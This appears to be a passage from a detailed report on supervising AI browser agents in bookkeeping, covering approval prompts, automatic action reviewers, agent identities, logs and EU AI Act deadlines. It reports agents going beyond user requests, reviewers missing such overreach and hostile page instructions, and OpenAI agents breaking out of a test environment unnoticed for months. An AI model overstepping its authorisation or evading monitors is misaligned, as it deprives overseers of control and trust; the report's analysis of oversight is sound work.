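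A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a product that already has EU safety rules, such as a medical device. The law firm Cobalt lists recruitment, creditworthiness assessment, education, law enforcement and border control among the high-risk uses.

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system for a listed use that is on the market before the 2027 date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

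Routine bookkeeping isn't among the high-risk uses, so an agent that copies supplier invoices would almost certainly fall outside Article 14. The company therefore has to decide for itself how much human approval it wants for that job. The same agent could fall under Article 14 if the company used it to screen job applicants or judge whether a person should get credit. Even then, some minor tasks are exempt. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, gives the example of preparatory work that a person follows up and that doesn't itself endanger anyone's fundamental rights.

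### Approving 400 invoices

An employee asked to approve an entry can check whether it is correct only if the prompt shows the source value beside the entered value. A prompt that reads "Save invoice INV-0457 for 1,234.50?" gives the employee no reason to object, because it doesn't show the correct amount, 1,284.50. A useful prompt would look more like this invented example, in which four of the six fields are wrong.

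| Field | On the supplier's invoice | In the accounting form |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Harlow Paper Ltd | Harlow Papers Ltd |
| Invoice number | INV-0457 | INV-0457 |
| Invoice date | 03/04/2026 | 4 March 2026 |
| Due date | None | 3 April 2026 |
| Net amount | 1,284.50 | 1,234.50 |
| Tax | 256.90 | 256.90 |

The middle column has to come straight from the portal, as a cropped image of the invoice or as text that ordinary software copies from the page. If the agent fills in that column from its own reading, a misread amount will appear as 1,234.50 in both columns. The right-hand column should show what the form contains, not what the agent reports typing. The form's date should spell out the month, because 03/04 in both columns could stand for two different dates. The employee still has to know that this supplier puts the day first.

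Even this prompt misses some errors. If the agent enters an invoice twice, all six fields match the second time too, so the prompt doesn't reveal the duplicate unless it also mentions the earlier entry. If the agent skips an invoice, no prompt appears.

If the agent prompts the employee for every invoice, the employee has to compare 2,400 pairs of values. At 20 seconds per invoice, that takes about two hours and 13 minutes. This may still be faster than typing everything by hand, but the prompts arrive throughout the run, so the employee can't concentrate on anything else. After 200 correct invoices, they may also start approving the rest without reading them.

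One approval for the whole batch is much less disruptive. If the accounting system allows it, the agent could save all 400 invoices as drafts, and the employee could approve them together before they enter the accounts. The approval screen can show the number of invoices and their total value on both sites, which would reveal that the agent had entered only 399. These figures must again come from the two systems, not the agent's own notes. But equal totals can't reveal a wrong supplier or a wrong date. The employee would have to check the same 2,400 pairs to find those errors, and a single Approve button makes it easy to skip that work.

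The company could instead require approval only for invoices above a set amount. If 40 of the 400 invoices exceed that amount, checking them takes about 13 minutes and may cover most of the money. But if errors are equally likely in every field, nine in ten of them will be in the 360 invoices that nobody checks. That is about 4.3 of the 4.8 wrong values per batch assumed earlier.

A limit can also fail because of the error it should catch. If the agent reads 12,845.00 as 1,284.50 and the limit is 5,000, the invoice appears to be too small to need approval. The software should therefore ask whenever the source amount or the entered amount is above the limit. It could also ask about unusual invoices of any size, such as one from a supplier the company has never paid before or one without a due date.

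The department can usually correct an invoice entry until the company pays. Payments are hard to undo, and they happen far less often than an agent fills in a field, so asking a person to approve each one takes little of their time. This prompt would stop an agent that had gone beyond its task and started paying suppliers. But if the prompt takes its amount from the accounting system, it will show the incorrect 1,234.50, and the person approving it will see the mistake only if the original invoice is also on the screen.

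## The case for software that reviews each action

People may stop reading approval prompts when they have hundreds to answer, so several developers hand most approvals to an action reviewer. This is software, usually a second model, that allows or blocks each action before it happens. A person decides only the few cases the software can't settle.

Supporters of this approach think frequent approval prompts are themselves a safety problem. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe the reviewer in Cursor, a programming tool, and argue that approval means less once people stop reading carefully. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, make the same case for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. They write that frustrated users switch off the protections altogether or permanently approve every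 command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the drop in interruptions with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, so only three reached a person.

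Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the programming tool approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposes. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate shows that many people click through prompts by reflex. The contrast with plans fits that explanation, but it could also arise because most single commands are harmless and deserve approval, as Anthropic acknowledges, whereas users can reject a sensible plan in favour of a different approach. It is more telling that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

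Researchers outside these companies have found similar habits. In a screening survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review when they were rushed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to support a decision.

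### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is Anthropic's version of automatic review. According to its documentation, Claude Code first applies any fixed rules that allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then allows most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. A reviewer model, Claude Sonnet 5 by default, checks nearly everything else.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its actions, such as the text of a page the agent has read. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, leaving these out prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision and keeps instructions that an attacker hides in a web page from reaching the reviewer directly.

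Each review has up to two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model processes the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees. The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of them, compared with 0.4 per cent for the two stages together. But adding the second stage also raised the share of bad actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent in a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

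By default, the reviewer blocks actions that destroy data, send confidential material elsewhere, weaken security or affect other people's work without permission. Anything the agent does beyond what the user asked for counts as unauthorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches a shared computer cluster and tries to delete the job with the most similar name. The reviewer should block this because the job might belong to someone else.

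Users can state further limits in the conversation. An employee could write "don't approve any payments", and the reviewer should block payment approvals until the employee lifts the restriction. But Anthropic warns that the reviewer finds such a limit only by rereading the conversation, and in a long session the program may shorten the conversation and drop that message. A job with 400 invoices could easily run long enough for this to happen. Claude Code users can avoid the problem with a fixed rule that forbids the action.

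After a block, the agent receives a reason, often just the name of a rule, and usually looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and manual approval returns until the user approves the action in the prompt. If the 0.4 per cent rate of wrongful blocks held for an invoice job with 2,400 typed values and 400 saves, the reviewer would wrongly block about 11 actions, below the session limit of 20. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers with little transparency or user control.

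### From programming to the browser

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature in March 2026 as a research preview for programmers. In August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in "most Claude apps" on those plans the following week, but didn't name the apps.

Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, already had software that reviews actions. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August, explains that the extension approves actions with the same mechanism as auto mode in Claude Code, which checks actions such as opening a new website or typing text into a page against the user's original request. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists automatic approval as the default wherever the extension's side panel runs as a Cowork session,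 which includes the Max and Team plans. An accounts employee on a Team plan may therefore be using auto mode without having chosen it. According to *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, the separate built-in browser has the same checks.

In every mode, Claude in Chrome is not allowed to make purchases or financial transactions, and it must ask before entering potentially sensitive information. For work that involves money, such as the invoice job, the vendor's permissions guide advises users to stay close and review what Claude does, or to consider manual approval, rather than rely on auto mode alone.

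Google has published a similar design for the agent in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a "User Alignment Critic", a separate Gemini model that checks each planned action before the browser carries it out. The critic can veto an action that doesn't serve the user's goal. It sees only metadata describing the action, not the unfiltered web page, for the same reason that Anthropic withholds results from its reviewer. After a veto the agent has to plan again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user. Parker doesn't say how many vetoes it takes for this to happen and gives no error rates for the critic.

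Chrome's design also limits which websites the agent can use. A separate check identifies the sites relevant to the task and sorts them into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. In the invoice job, the supplier portal could be read-only and the accounting system writable, so the agent couldn't accidentally change anything in the portal. But at launch, Google used a simpler version that tracked only the writable sites.

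The two companies also involve people differently. Claude in Chrome refuses to make payments, while Chrome tries to pause and ask the user to approve or complete them. Chrome also asks before it opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. Google thus combines automatic review with the confirmation prompts described in the previous section, but uses the prompts for only a few kinds of action.

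### Evidence that software catches more than people

The main evidence for automatic review is an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

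| Who stopped the command | Commands out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 |
| Only auto mode | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

In total, the testers caught 143 commands (13.6 per cent) and auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent). If a tester had also reviewed every command that auto mode let through, and had made the same decisions as before, only six more would have been caught, for a total of 943.

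The testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate didn't change with the length of the session. The decline fits the claim that repeated prompts wear people out, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so they may account for some of it. In the invoice job, 350 of the 400 prompts would come after the fiftieth.

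Approving a bad command couldn't damage the testers' own files or their employer's accounts, so they may have been less careful than an employee would be. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the commands were programming commands. These are good reasons not to apply the 13.6 per cent figure to accounts staff, but they cast less doubt on the conclusion that auto mode was better at this task, because the gap is so large.

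Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a company's live database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

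This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual sessions look worse even if both methods were equally safe. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind were flagged. If the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode were no safer. Anthropic and outside testers also tested auto mode against attacks, but those tests don't measure bookkeeping accuracy.

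An independent study of everyday tasks found a much smaller difference. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people who didn't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, seven went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action and blocked an average of 59.6 per cent of the seven. In another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the user, and this group blocked 53.9 per cent.

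The ten actions the model passed on to users included all seven that should have been stopped, but the users then approved 46 per cent of those seven. They saw ten prompts instead of 18, but were no stricter. Auto mode normally blocks a suspicious action instead of asking the user, so Yan's study is mainly a warning about reviewers that refer suspicious actions to the user. With 34 people in one group and 44 in the other, the study can't settle which method is better. Some of the unrequested actions were also mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in both groups were happy for the agent to do.

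### Dangerous actions and incorrect ones

None of these experiments tested whether a reviewer notices a wrong figure. Suppose an employee asks the agent to copy invoices into the accounting system, and it types 1,234.50 into the net amount box when the invoice shows 1,284.50. Typing an amount into an invoice form fits the request, deletes nothing and sends no data to an unknown site. A reviewer that checks whether actions are safe and match the request would probably allow the wrong amount as readily as the right one.

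An action is dangerous because of what it does, such as deleting records or paying money, so a reviewer can often recognise the danger from the user's request and the action alone. An incorrect action can be exactly the kind the user requested and still contain the wrong value. The reviewer can't recognise that error without also seeing a document that shows the correct value, such as an invoice. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that when humans approve agents' actions, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

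Auto mode withholds that information from its reviewer by design. Anthropic acknowledges that if the agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against hostile web pages. If the browser version gives its reviewer the same material as Claude Code does, the reviewer also can't check whether a due date came from the portal or was invented.

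Most other errors in the invoice job would also get past the reviewer. When the agent skips an invoice, there is no action to review. When it leaves a page without saving a correction, the reviewer sees an ordinary change of page. A duplicate would be easier to catch, since the same invoice number appears in two of the agent's actions, but none of the default rules covers duplicate entries. Choosing the wrong one of two similar suppliers resembles the "cancel my job" example, but there the agent was about to delete something, which gave the reviewer a reason to stop it. Auto mode would probably stop none of the 4.8 wrong values per batch assumed earlier.

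Even some dangerous clicks may be hard to recognise, because the screen position or reference that the agent uses for a click doesn't show whether the button is labelled "Save draft" or "Approve payment". Anthropic's announcement of the browser version doesn't specify whether the reviewer also receives the label.

### The reply from supporters

Supporters can answer that they never offered the reviewer as a check on accuracy. Trębacz and colleagues designed theirs to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, and someone can usually correct an invoice before the company pays it. Manual prompts may not catch more errors either. If most testers approve a plainly dangerous command, an employee who has seen 200 correct invoices is unlikely to spot one wrong digit. On this view, the company loses little by removing the prompts, and the employee can spend the two hours and 13 minutes this saves on checking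 the finished entries.

This is a good argument against prompts that nobody reads, but a weaker one against the side-by-side prompt described in the previous section, which Anthropic's experiment didn't test. The argument also depends on someone doing the later check. An employee can easily correct a wrong invoice only if they know it is wrong, and auto mode gives them no reason to look. The permissions guide says that "every action still gets reviewed before it happens", which an accounts employee could easily take to mean that the amounts are right.

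Supporters can also improve the reviewer by giving it clearer rules and more information. Cursor's reviewer, for instance, can open files before it decides. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested how much this helps. They gave three programming agents deliberately vague tasks, such as a request to delete old files that didn't specify whose files the agent could delete. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of the 24 actions that exceeded what the user had authorized, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35.

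The vague requests were the main cause. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing rule to the request and submitted the same actions again, Claude Code's reviewer missed 8 per cent and the other two missed between 20 and 26 per cent. The reviewers also wrongly blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the rules stated, none proposed an action that went too far.

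Yang and colleagues also tried ten other reviewer set-ups, using nine models. Telling the reviewers the rules cut the average miss rate from 58 to 9 per cent, and also showing them the results of earlier actions cut it to 2 per cent. The results mattered most when the agent cancelled a job by its number, because the number alone doesn't show who owns the job. Reviewers who were told the rule missed 60 per cent of the wrong cancellations without the results and 4 per cent with them. Without the rule, extra information didn't reduce misses overall.

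Like a wrong job number, a wrong amount such as 1,234.50 can be spotted only by comparing it with the invoice. A reviewer that had the invoice and the rule "the typed amount must equal the net amount on the invoice" could probably catch many misread digits. It would be doing much the same check as a model that judges finished work, only earlier. None of these studies tested this on figures, and it would have drawbacks. Text from the portal could carry hostile instructions to the reviewer, and Anthropic found that its reviewer was worse at spotting when the agent overstepped if it also received the agent's messages and results. If the invoice is a blurred scan, the reviewer may misread the same digit as the agent.

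A reviewer can also detect a broken rule and still approve the action. In one of the tests with the rules stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 excessive actions as poorly authorised. Of those, it blocked all 46 it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, nearly always on the grounds that they were small or reversible. An error of 50.00 in an unpaid invoice is also small and reversible, so for bookkeeping the reviewer would need an instruction to block every mismatch.

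## The case for separate agent accounts, narrow permissions and full logs

Even if an action reviewer blocked every mismatch, the agent's entries would still appear under the employee's name. If someone finds a wrong date three weeks later, the ledger doesn't show whether the employee or the agent typed it, or which other entries might have the same fault.

Specialists in login systems would first stop agents from using a person's own login. They argue that an organisation can correct and answer for an agent's work only if it knows which agent did what, for whom and with what authority. The OpenID Foundation is a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards. A group of its members advises NIST, the US standards agency, that agents need their own identities instead of borrowed credentials, and calls this "the single most important recommendation we offer" (*Response to NIST Request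 for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, 2026).

Its members report that some insurers' agents decide claims while signed in as human adjusters, and that some private equity firms' agents search deal documents with a partner's login. The logs record all of this work as done by the people. The group includes security vendors, who may profit from its advice, and it doesn't say how many companies it observed. But the accounts department has the same problem the group describes.

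The benefit is clearest when the department has to correct an error. Suppose the employee typed 150 invoices by hand in the month the agent copied its 400, and the accountant finds that the agent misread one supplier's date format. If the agent's entries are under its own name, the accountant can find and correct the ones for that supplier. If all 550 entries are under the employee's name, the accountant first has to work out who typed what.

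### How delegation works

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an earlier OpenID Foundation paper, contrasts impersonation with delegation. An agent in an employee's session impersonates the employee, because the website receives nothing that identifies the agent. Under delegation, the agent presents a token that names both the employee who gave the authority and the agent that is using it. In the invoice job, this would work as follows:

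1. An administrator registers the agent in the company's login service under its own name, such as "invoice-agent", and gives it its own credentials.
2. The employee signs in to the login service and agrees that the agent may enter invoices on their behalf.
3. The agent proves its identity with its own credentials and asks the login service for a token.
4. The login service checks the company's rules and issues a signed token that contains both names and a set of limits.
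5. The agent sends the token with each request. The accounting system checks the signature and the limits, then records both names beside the entry.
6. The token expires after a few minutes, and the agent has to ask for a new one.

The token might contain the following information. The values are invented, but the abbreviations are standard.

| Part of the token | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
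| sub | employee-2041 | The user who delegated the work |
| act | invoice-agent | The agent doing the work |
| aud | accounting-system | The only application that should accept the token |
| scope | invoices:draft | What the agent may do there |
| exp | 12 May, 10:15 | When the token stops working |

A session cookie usually has no such limits and may work for days. With the token in the table, the agent couldn't approve a payment even if the employee could. The company could also cancel the agent's credentials without locking the employee out.

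The OpenID group recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes, but its members have seen companies store tokens that last four months. A job with 400 invoices will outlast a token of a few minutes, so the agent has to renew it repeatedly. The login service can refuse any renewal, for example because the employee has left the company or withdrawn the permission.

The login service can also require a person's approval before it gives the agent a token. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, describes a method called CIBA, in which the service sends the approval request to the user's phone. A company could reserve this for rare and risky rights, such as approving a payment. The OpenID group wants users to set most of the rules in advance so that they don't approve requests without thinking.

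Like today's action reviewers, narrow permissions do little to stop wrong figures. A company could cap amounts at, say, 5,000, which would stop the agent from entering 128,450 after missing a decimal point. But most misread digits produce an amount below the cap, and the cap would also block genuine large invoices.

### What is standard and what is still a draft

Much of the technology needed already exists, mainly OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access without handing over a password. A related standard from 2020 defines the "act" field, which identifies the party acting for the user. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, also recommends SPIFFE, a framework that gives each piece of software its own cryptographic identity. According to the post, companies can already issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions.

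There is less agreement on how to apply these standards to agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most of the internet's technical standards, has received several proposals as Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless renewed. One of these, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025), would limit the user's consent to one specific agent and require that agent to prove its identity before it received a token. The draft expired in February 2026.

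An IETF working group adopted another proposal, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues' *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), and replaced it with a draft of its own. Adoption gives the proposal more support than an individual draft has, but the group can still change it. In *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (2026), Chen, Yao and colleagues find "fundamental mismatches" between OAuth 2.0 and what agents need, and call for new extensions.

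NIST is at an even earlier stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues described a possible project to demonstrate how existing standards could work for agents, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked the public how agents could keep tamper-proof logs, how to link an agent's action to a person's approval, and how to grant an agent only the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict what those are.

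The paper received more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk in November. The listing still describes the project as planned. In September, NIST published the final version of its more general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

If the invoice agent hands the scanned invoices to a second agent, the accounting system should be able to verify that the employee authorised the first agent and that the first authorised the second. *AI Identity* reports that the lack of a standard format for this chain of authorisation is "a blocking gap for enterprise adoption".

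### Applications without agent accounts

Many of the applications for which companies want a browser agent don't support delegation. OAuth tokens usually go to an API, an interface through which programs exchange data directly, whereas a browser agent clicks in web pages that use a session cookie. If the accounting system has a good API that accepts delegated tokens, the company may not need a browser agent for it. Browser agents are most useful for old applications without an API, which are also the least likely to accept a token that names two parties.

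The practical substitute is to give the agent an ordinary user account that allows only drafts, as described earlier. This gives the company most of the benefit, but the ledger doesn't show which employee gave the instruction, so the company needs its own record of who started each run. If the agent signed in with an unchanging password stored in a file, that would recreate the problem of long-lived credentials that NIST warns about.

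The supplier portal is harder because the supplier controls it. A small supplier may provide only one login per customer and have no reason to create another for an agent. It may also prohibit agents.

Amazon and Perplexity are in a legal dispute over whether a website can enforce such a ban. The agent in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop in a customer's signed-in Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025, arguing that agents must identify themselves and that a website may turn them away. Perplexity argues that its agent works for the customer and should have the same access. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco provisionally ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' password-protected accounts, but an appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

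If courts ultimately accept Amazon's argument, an employee's consent won't be enough to let an agent into a portal whose owner objects. The dispute also shows why some vendors may not want their agents to identify themselves. Doing so leaves clearer records but makes it easier for websites to block the agents.

### Telling an agent from an employee in one session

Companies that can't create a separate account might try to identify the agent's work by its behaviour. DTEX, which sells software for monitoring employees' computers, tested how well this works with Anthropic's Claude Cowork. According to IT Brief Australia's *Agentic AI can move data in under 30 minutes* (2026), an agent using a browser extension took 24 minutes to open the customer system Salesforce, summarise the sales deals at risk, copy the data and paste it into an Outlook draft. In another test, Cowork archived selected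 files from the computer and transferred the archive in 10 minutes.

Both jobs looked much like ordinary work by the employee, and DTEX warns that analysts may struggle to tell the agent's work from the employee's within one session. But the agent left repeatable traces on the computer, such as characteristic sequences of programs starting one another and messages from the browser extension to an outside AI service. An investigator with access to these traces could often establish that an agent was active.

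A company that sells this kind of monitoring staged these tests, which concerned data leaving a company rather than wrong entries. The traces might show the accounts department that an agent was running between 10:00 and 12:00, but if the employee was also entering invoices in another tab, they wouldn't necessarily show whether the agent or the employee typed 1,234.50.

### What companies can control today

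Current products provide parts of this system, mostly on the agent's side. Berschadski explains that the paid business version of Chrome applies a company's data rules to agents as well as employees. For example, it can block an attempt to send financial data to a public chatbot. This protects confidential invoices, but it doesn't stop an agent from typing a wrong amount into the company's own accounting system.

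Chrome's agent also keeps a work log in the browser tab, where the employee can follow its reasoning and step in. Berschadski presents the log as a tool for the employee and doesn't mention a central copy. If there isn't one, an accountant with a question three weeks later has to rely on whatever remains in the employee's browser.

Anthropic lets administrators restrict Claude in Chrome to approved sites. In August 2026, it also gave companies access to transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' computers, through an interface for compliance records. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026), which promotes a security vendor's products, points out that the interface doesn't cover local settings, scripts that run automatically during a session, or models from other companies. The transcripts come from Claude Code, a programming tool, so a department that uses the browser extension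 should check which of its sessions the interface covers.

Microsoft has gone furthest towards separate identities. Its Entra directory, where many companies manage their employees' accounts, can also hold identities for agents. But this helps with the ledger only if the accounting system accepts and records the agent's identity. When OpenAI's Atlas browser came out in October 2025, its activity didn't reach the interface that business customers use to export their ChatGPT records. None of these controls covers an agent that an employee has installed without telling the company.

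### A log entry for one invoice

A log that lists only clicks is of little use to an accountant. The OpenID group wants systems to record the agent, the person it acts for, who granted the permission, and the permission's limits and duration. These details establish who was responsible, but an accountant looking for a wrong figure also needs a log that includes the figures.

The table shows a hypothetical log entry for the net amount on one invoice, which the agent misread as 1,234.50 instead of 1,284.50. The middle column shows the agent's own log. The right-hand column shows a log made by separate software, which copied the text from the portal, recorded what the agent typed and reopened the saved invoice.

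| Item | Agent's own log | Log kept by separate software |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | invoice-agent, run 118 | invoice-agent, run 118 |
| User | employee-2041 | employee-2041 |
| Source page | Supplier portal, INV-0457 | Supplier portal, INV-0457, with a cropped image |
| Value seen | 1,234.50 | 1,284.50 |
| Value entered | 1,234.50 | 1,234.50 |
| Rule applied | Copy the amount marked "Net"; no approval below 5,000 | Copy the amount marked "Net"; no approval below 5,000 |
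| Approver | None | None |
| Stored value afterwards | 1,234.50 | 1,234.50 |

The agent's own log shows no error, because the misread amount appears in all three places. The log produced by separate software reveals the error, because the first amount differs from the other two. If the invoice is a scan, however, the separate software could misread the digits too.

The stored value should come from a fresh copy of the saved invoice, because a screenshot may show an edit that the agent never saved.

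The next table applies the better log to the seven errors from the invoice job.

| Error | What the log contains | Does it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread digit | 1,284.50 seen, 1,234.50 entered | Yes |
| Wrong supplier | Harlow Paper Ltd seen, Harlow Papers Ltd stored | Yes, but harmless differences in spelling will cause false alarms |
| Wrong period | 03/04 seen, 4 March stored | Only to someone who knows that the supplier puts the day first |
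| Duplicate | Two entries with the same source page | Yes, if someone compares the entries |
| Skipped row | Nothing | No |
| Unsaved edit | New amount entered, old amount stored | Yes |
| Invented value | No due date seen, 3 April entered | Yes |

The wrong date shows why the log should include the rule the agent used. If an entry includes the rule "read dates as month first", anyone who knows the supplier can see that the agent's assumption is wrong. A search for that rule would also find every other invoice to which the agent applied it. A skipped invoice leaves no entry, so the log would have to begin with a list of the 400 invoices on the portal.

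### A correct value with a faulty trace

Logs can also reveal a mistake in how the agent got a value, even when the value is correct. Suppose an invoice shows its due date on a second page, and the agent copies the date from another invoice by the same supplier instead of opening that page. If both invoices have the same due date, the entry is right, and a check of the ledger finds nothing wrong. But the agent may do the same next month, when the dates differ. A log that records the source page would show where the agent got the date.

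Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, measured how often correct answers rest on faulty work of this kind. They studied agents that answer questions by writing database queries. In their view, a trace should record every choice that affects the result and contain a runnable query. The query must use fields that exist and do what the user asked. Rerunning it on the same data should give the same result, and the agent's answer must follow from that result. A reviewer must also be able to inspect the whole process.

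Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, wrote queries to answer 100 questions under three sets of instructions. Under the first, it wrote the query directly. Under the second, it first summarised its plan. Under the third, it first filled in an "execution contract", a structured list of the tables, filters and calculations the query would use. A program then compared each query with a reference query.

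| Instructions | Correct answers out of 100 | Correct answers with a faulty trace |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 20 | 11 |
| Summary first | 22 | 13 |
| Contract first | 24 | 11 |

Of the 66 correct answers, 35 came from queries that failed the check. This probably overstates the problem, because the program also rejected some valid queries that it couldn't match to the reference. The samples are also too small to show that the contract helped, because the share of faulty traces among correct answers produced under the contract could plausibly be from 26 to 67 per cent. Copying an invoice field requires far less interpretation than writing a query, so the share in the invoice job should be much lower. The study is better evidence that an agent can reach a correct result through faulty work than of how often this happens.

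The contract may still be useful for invoices. The agent could write its rules for dates, net amounts and missing due dates into the plan that the employee approves before the run, and the log could later show which invoices did not follow them.

### Confidential data in the logs

A full log copies much of what the agent sees. If the agent takes five screenshots per invoice, the job produces 2,000 images, which may contain bank details, names and prices that the supplier doesn't want others to know. Someone who isn't allowed to open the accounting system might be able to read the same information in the logs. Dutta and Moharir recommend protecting logs as carefully as other business data, by restricting access, removing sensitive details and limiting how long the company keeps the logs.

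Recording only the six values and a cropped image of each would avoid much of this problem, but it would leave out whatever the agent did elsewhere, such as changing the name of a user account. A company could keep full screenshots until it has closed the month's books, and keep the values and cropped images for longer.

The EU AI Act also requires logs, but only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Like the duties on human oversight, these logging duties were postponed to December 2027 for the listed uses.

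The Act leaves the contents of the log largely open, except for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The invoice job would almost certainly fall outside these rules too. Even if they applied, six months would be too short for some accounting errors, because an auditor may not question a February invoice until the following January.

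### Logs that nobody reads

A company can collect all this information and still miss the error. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its agents had broken out of a test environment, and then began searching its internal logs for other unauthorised activity. In September, Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported in the Reuters article *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that the review would take months. Some of the agents' actions had gone unnoticed for months, and outside researchers rather than OpenAI had discovered many of the incidents.

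OpenAI's agent review covers 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which cites OpenAI and the Guardian. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10 per cent of its agents' activity logs.

An accounts department has far fewer records and its agents do much simpler work, but it has the same problem if it stores logs without deciding who will look at them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends monitoring for unexpected activity and testing the monitors, as well as keeping evidence. The advice is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but it may also apply to companies that use them.

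For the invoice job, ordinary software could compare the value the agent saw, the value it entered and the value stored for all 2,400 fields each night. At the error rate assumed earlier, it would find at most about five wrong values per batch, plus some false alarms from differences in spelling or number format. A person could check these in a few minutes. If nobody is assigned to do this, probably no one will open the log until a supplier complains.

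## The case for checking the records instead of the run

Accountants have an older way of finding wrong entries that works even if nobody kept a log. They compare the stored records with other records that should agree and explain every difference. On this view, the accounts department needs to know whether the 400 invoices in the accounting system are right, and it can test that without knowing how the agent worked.

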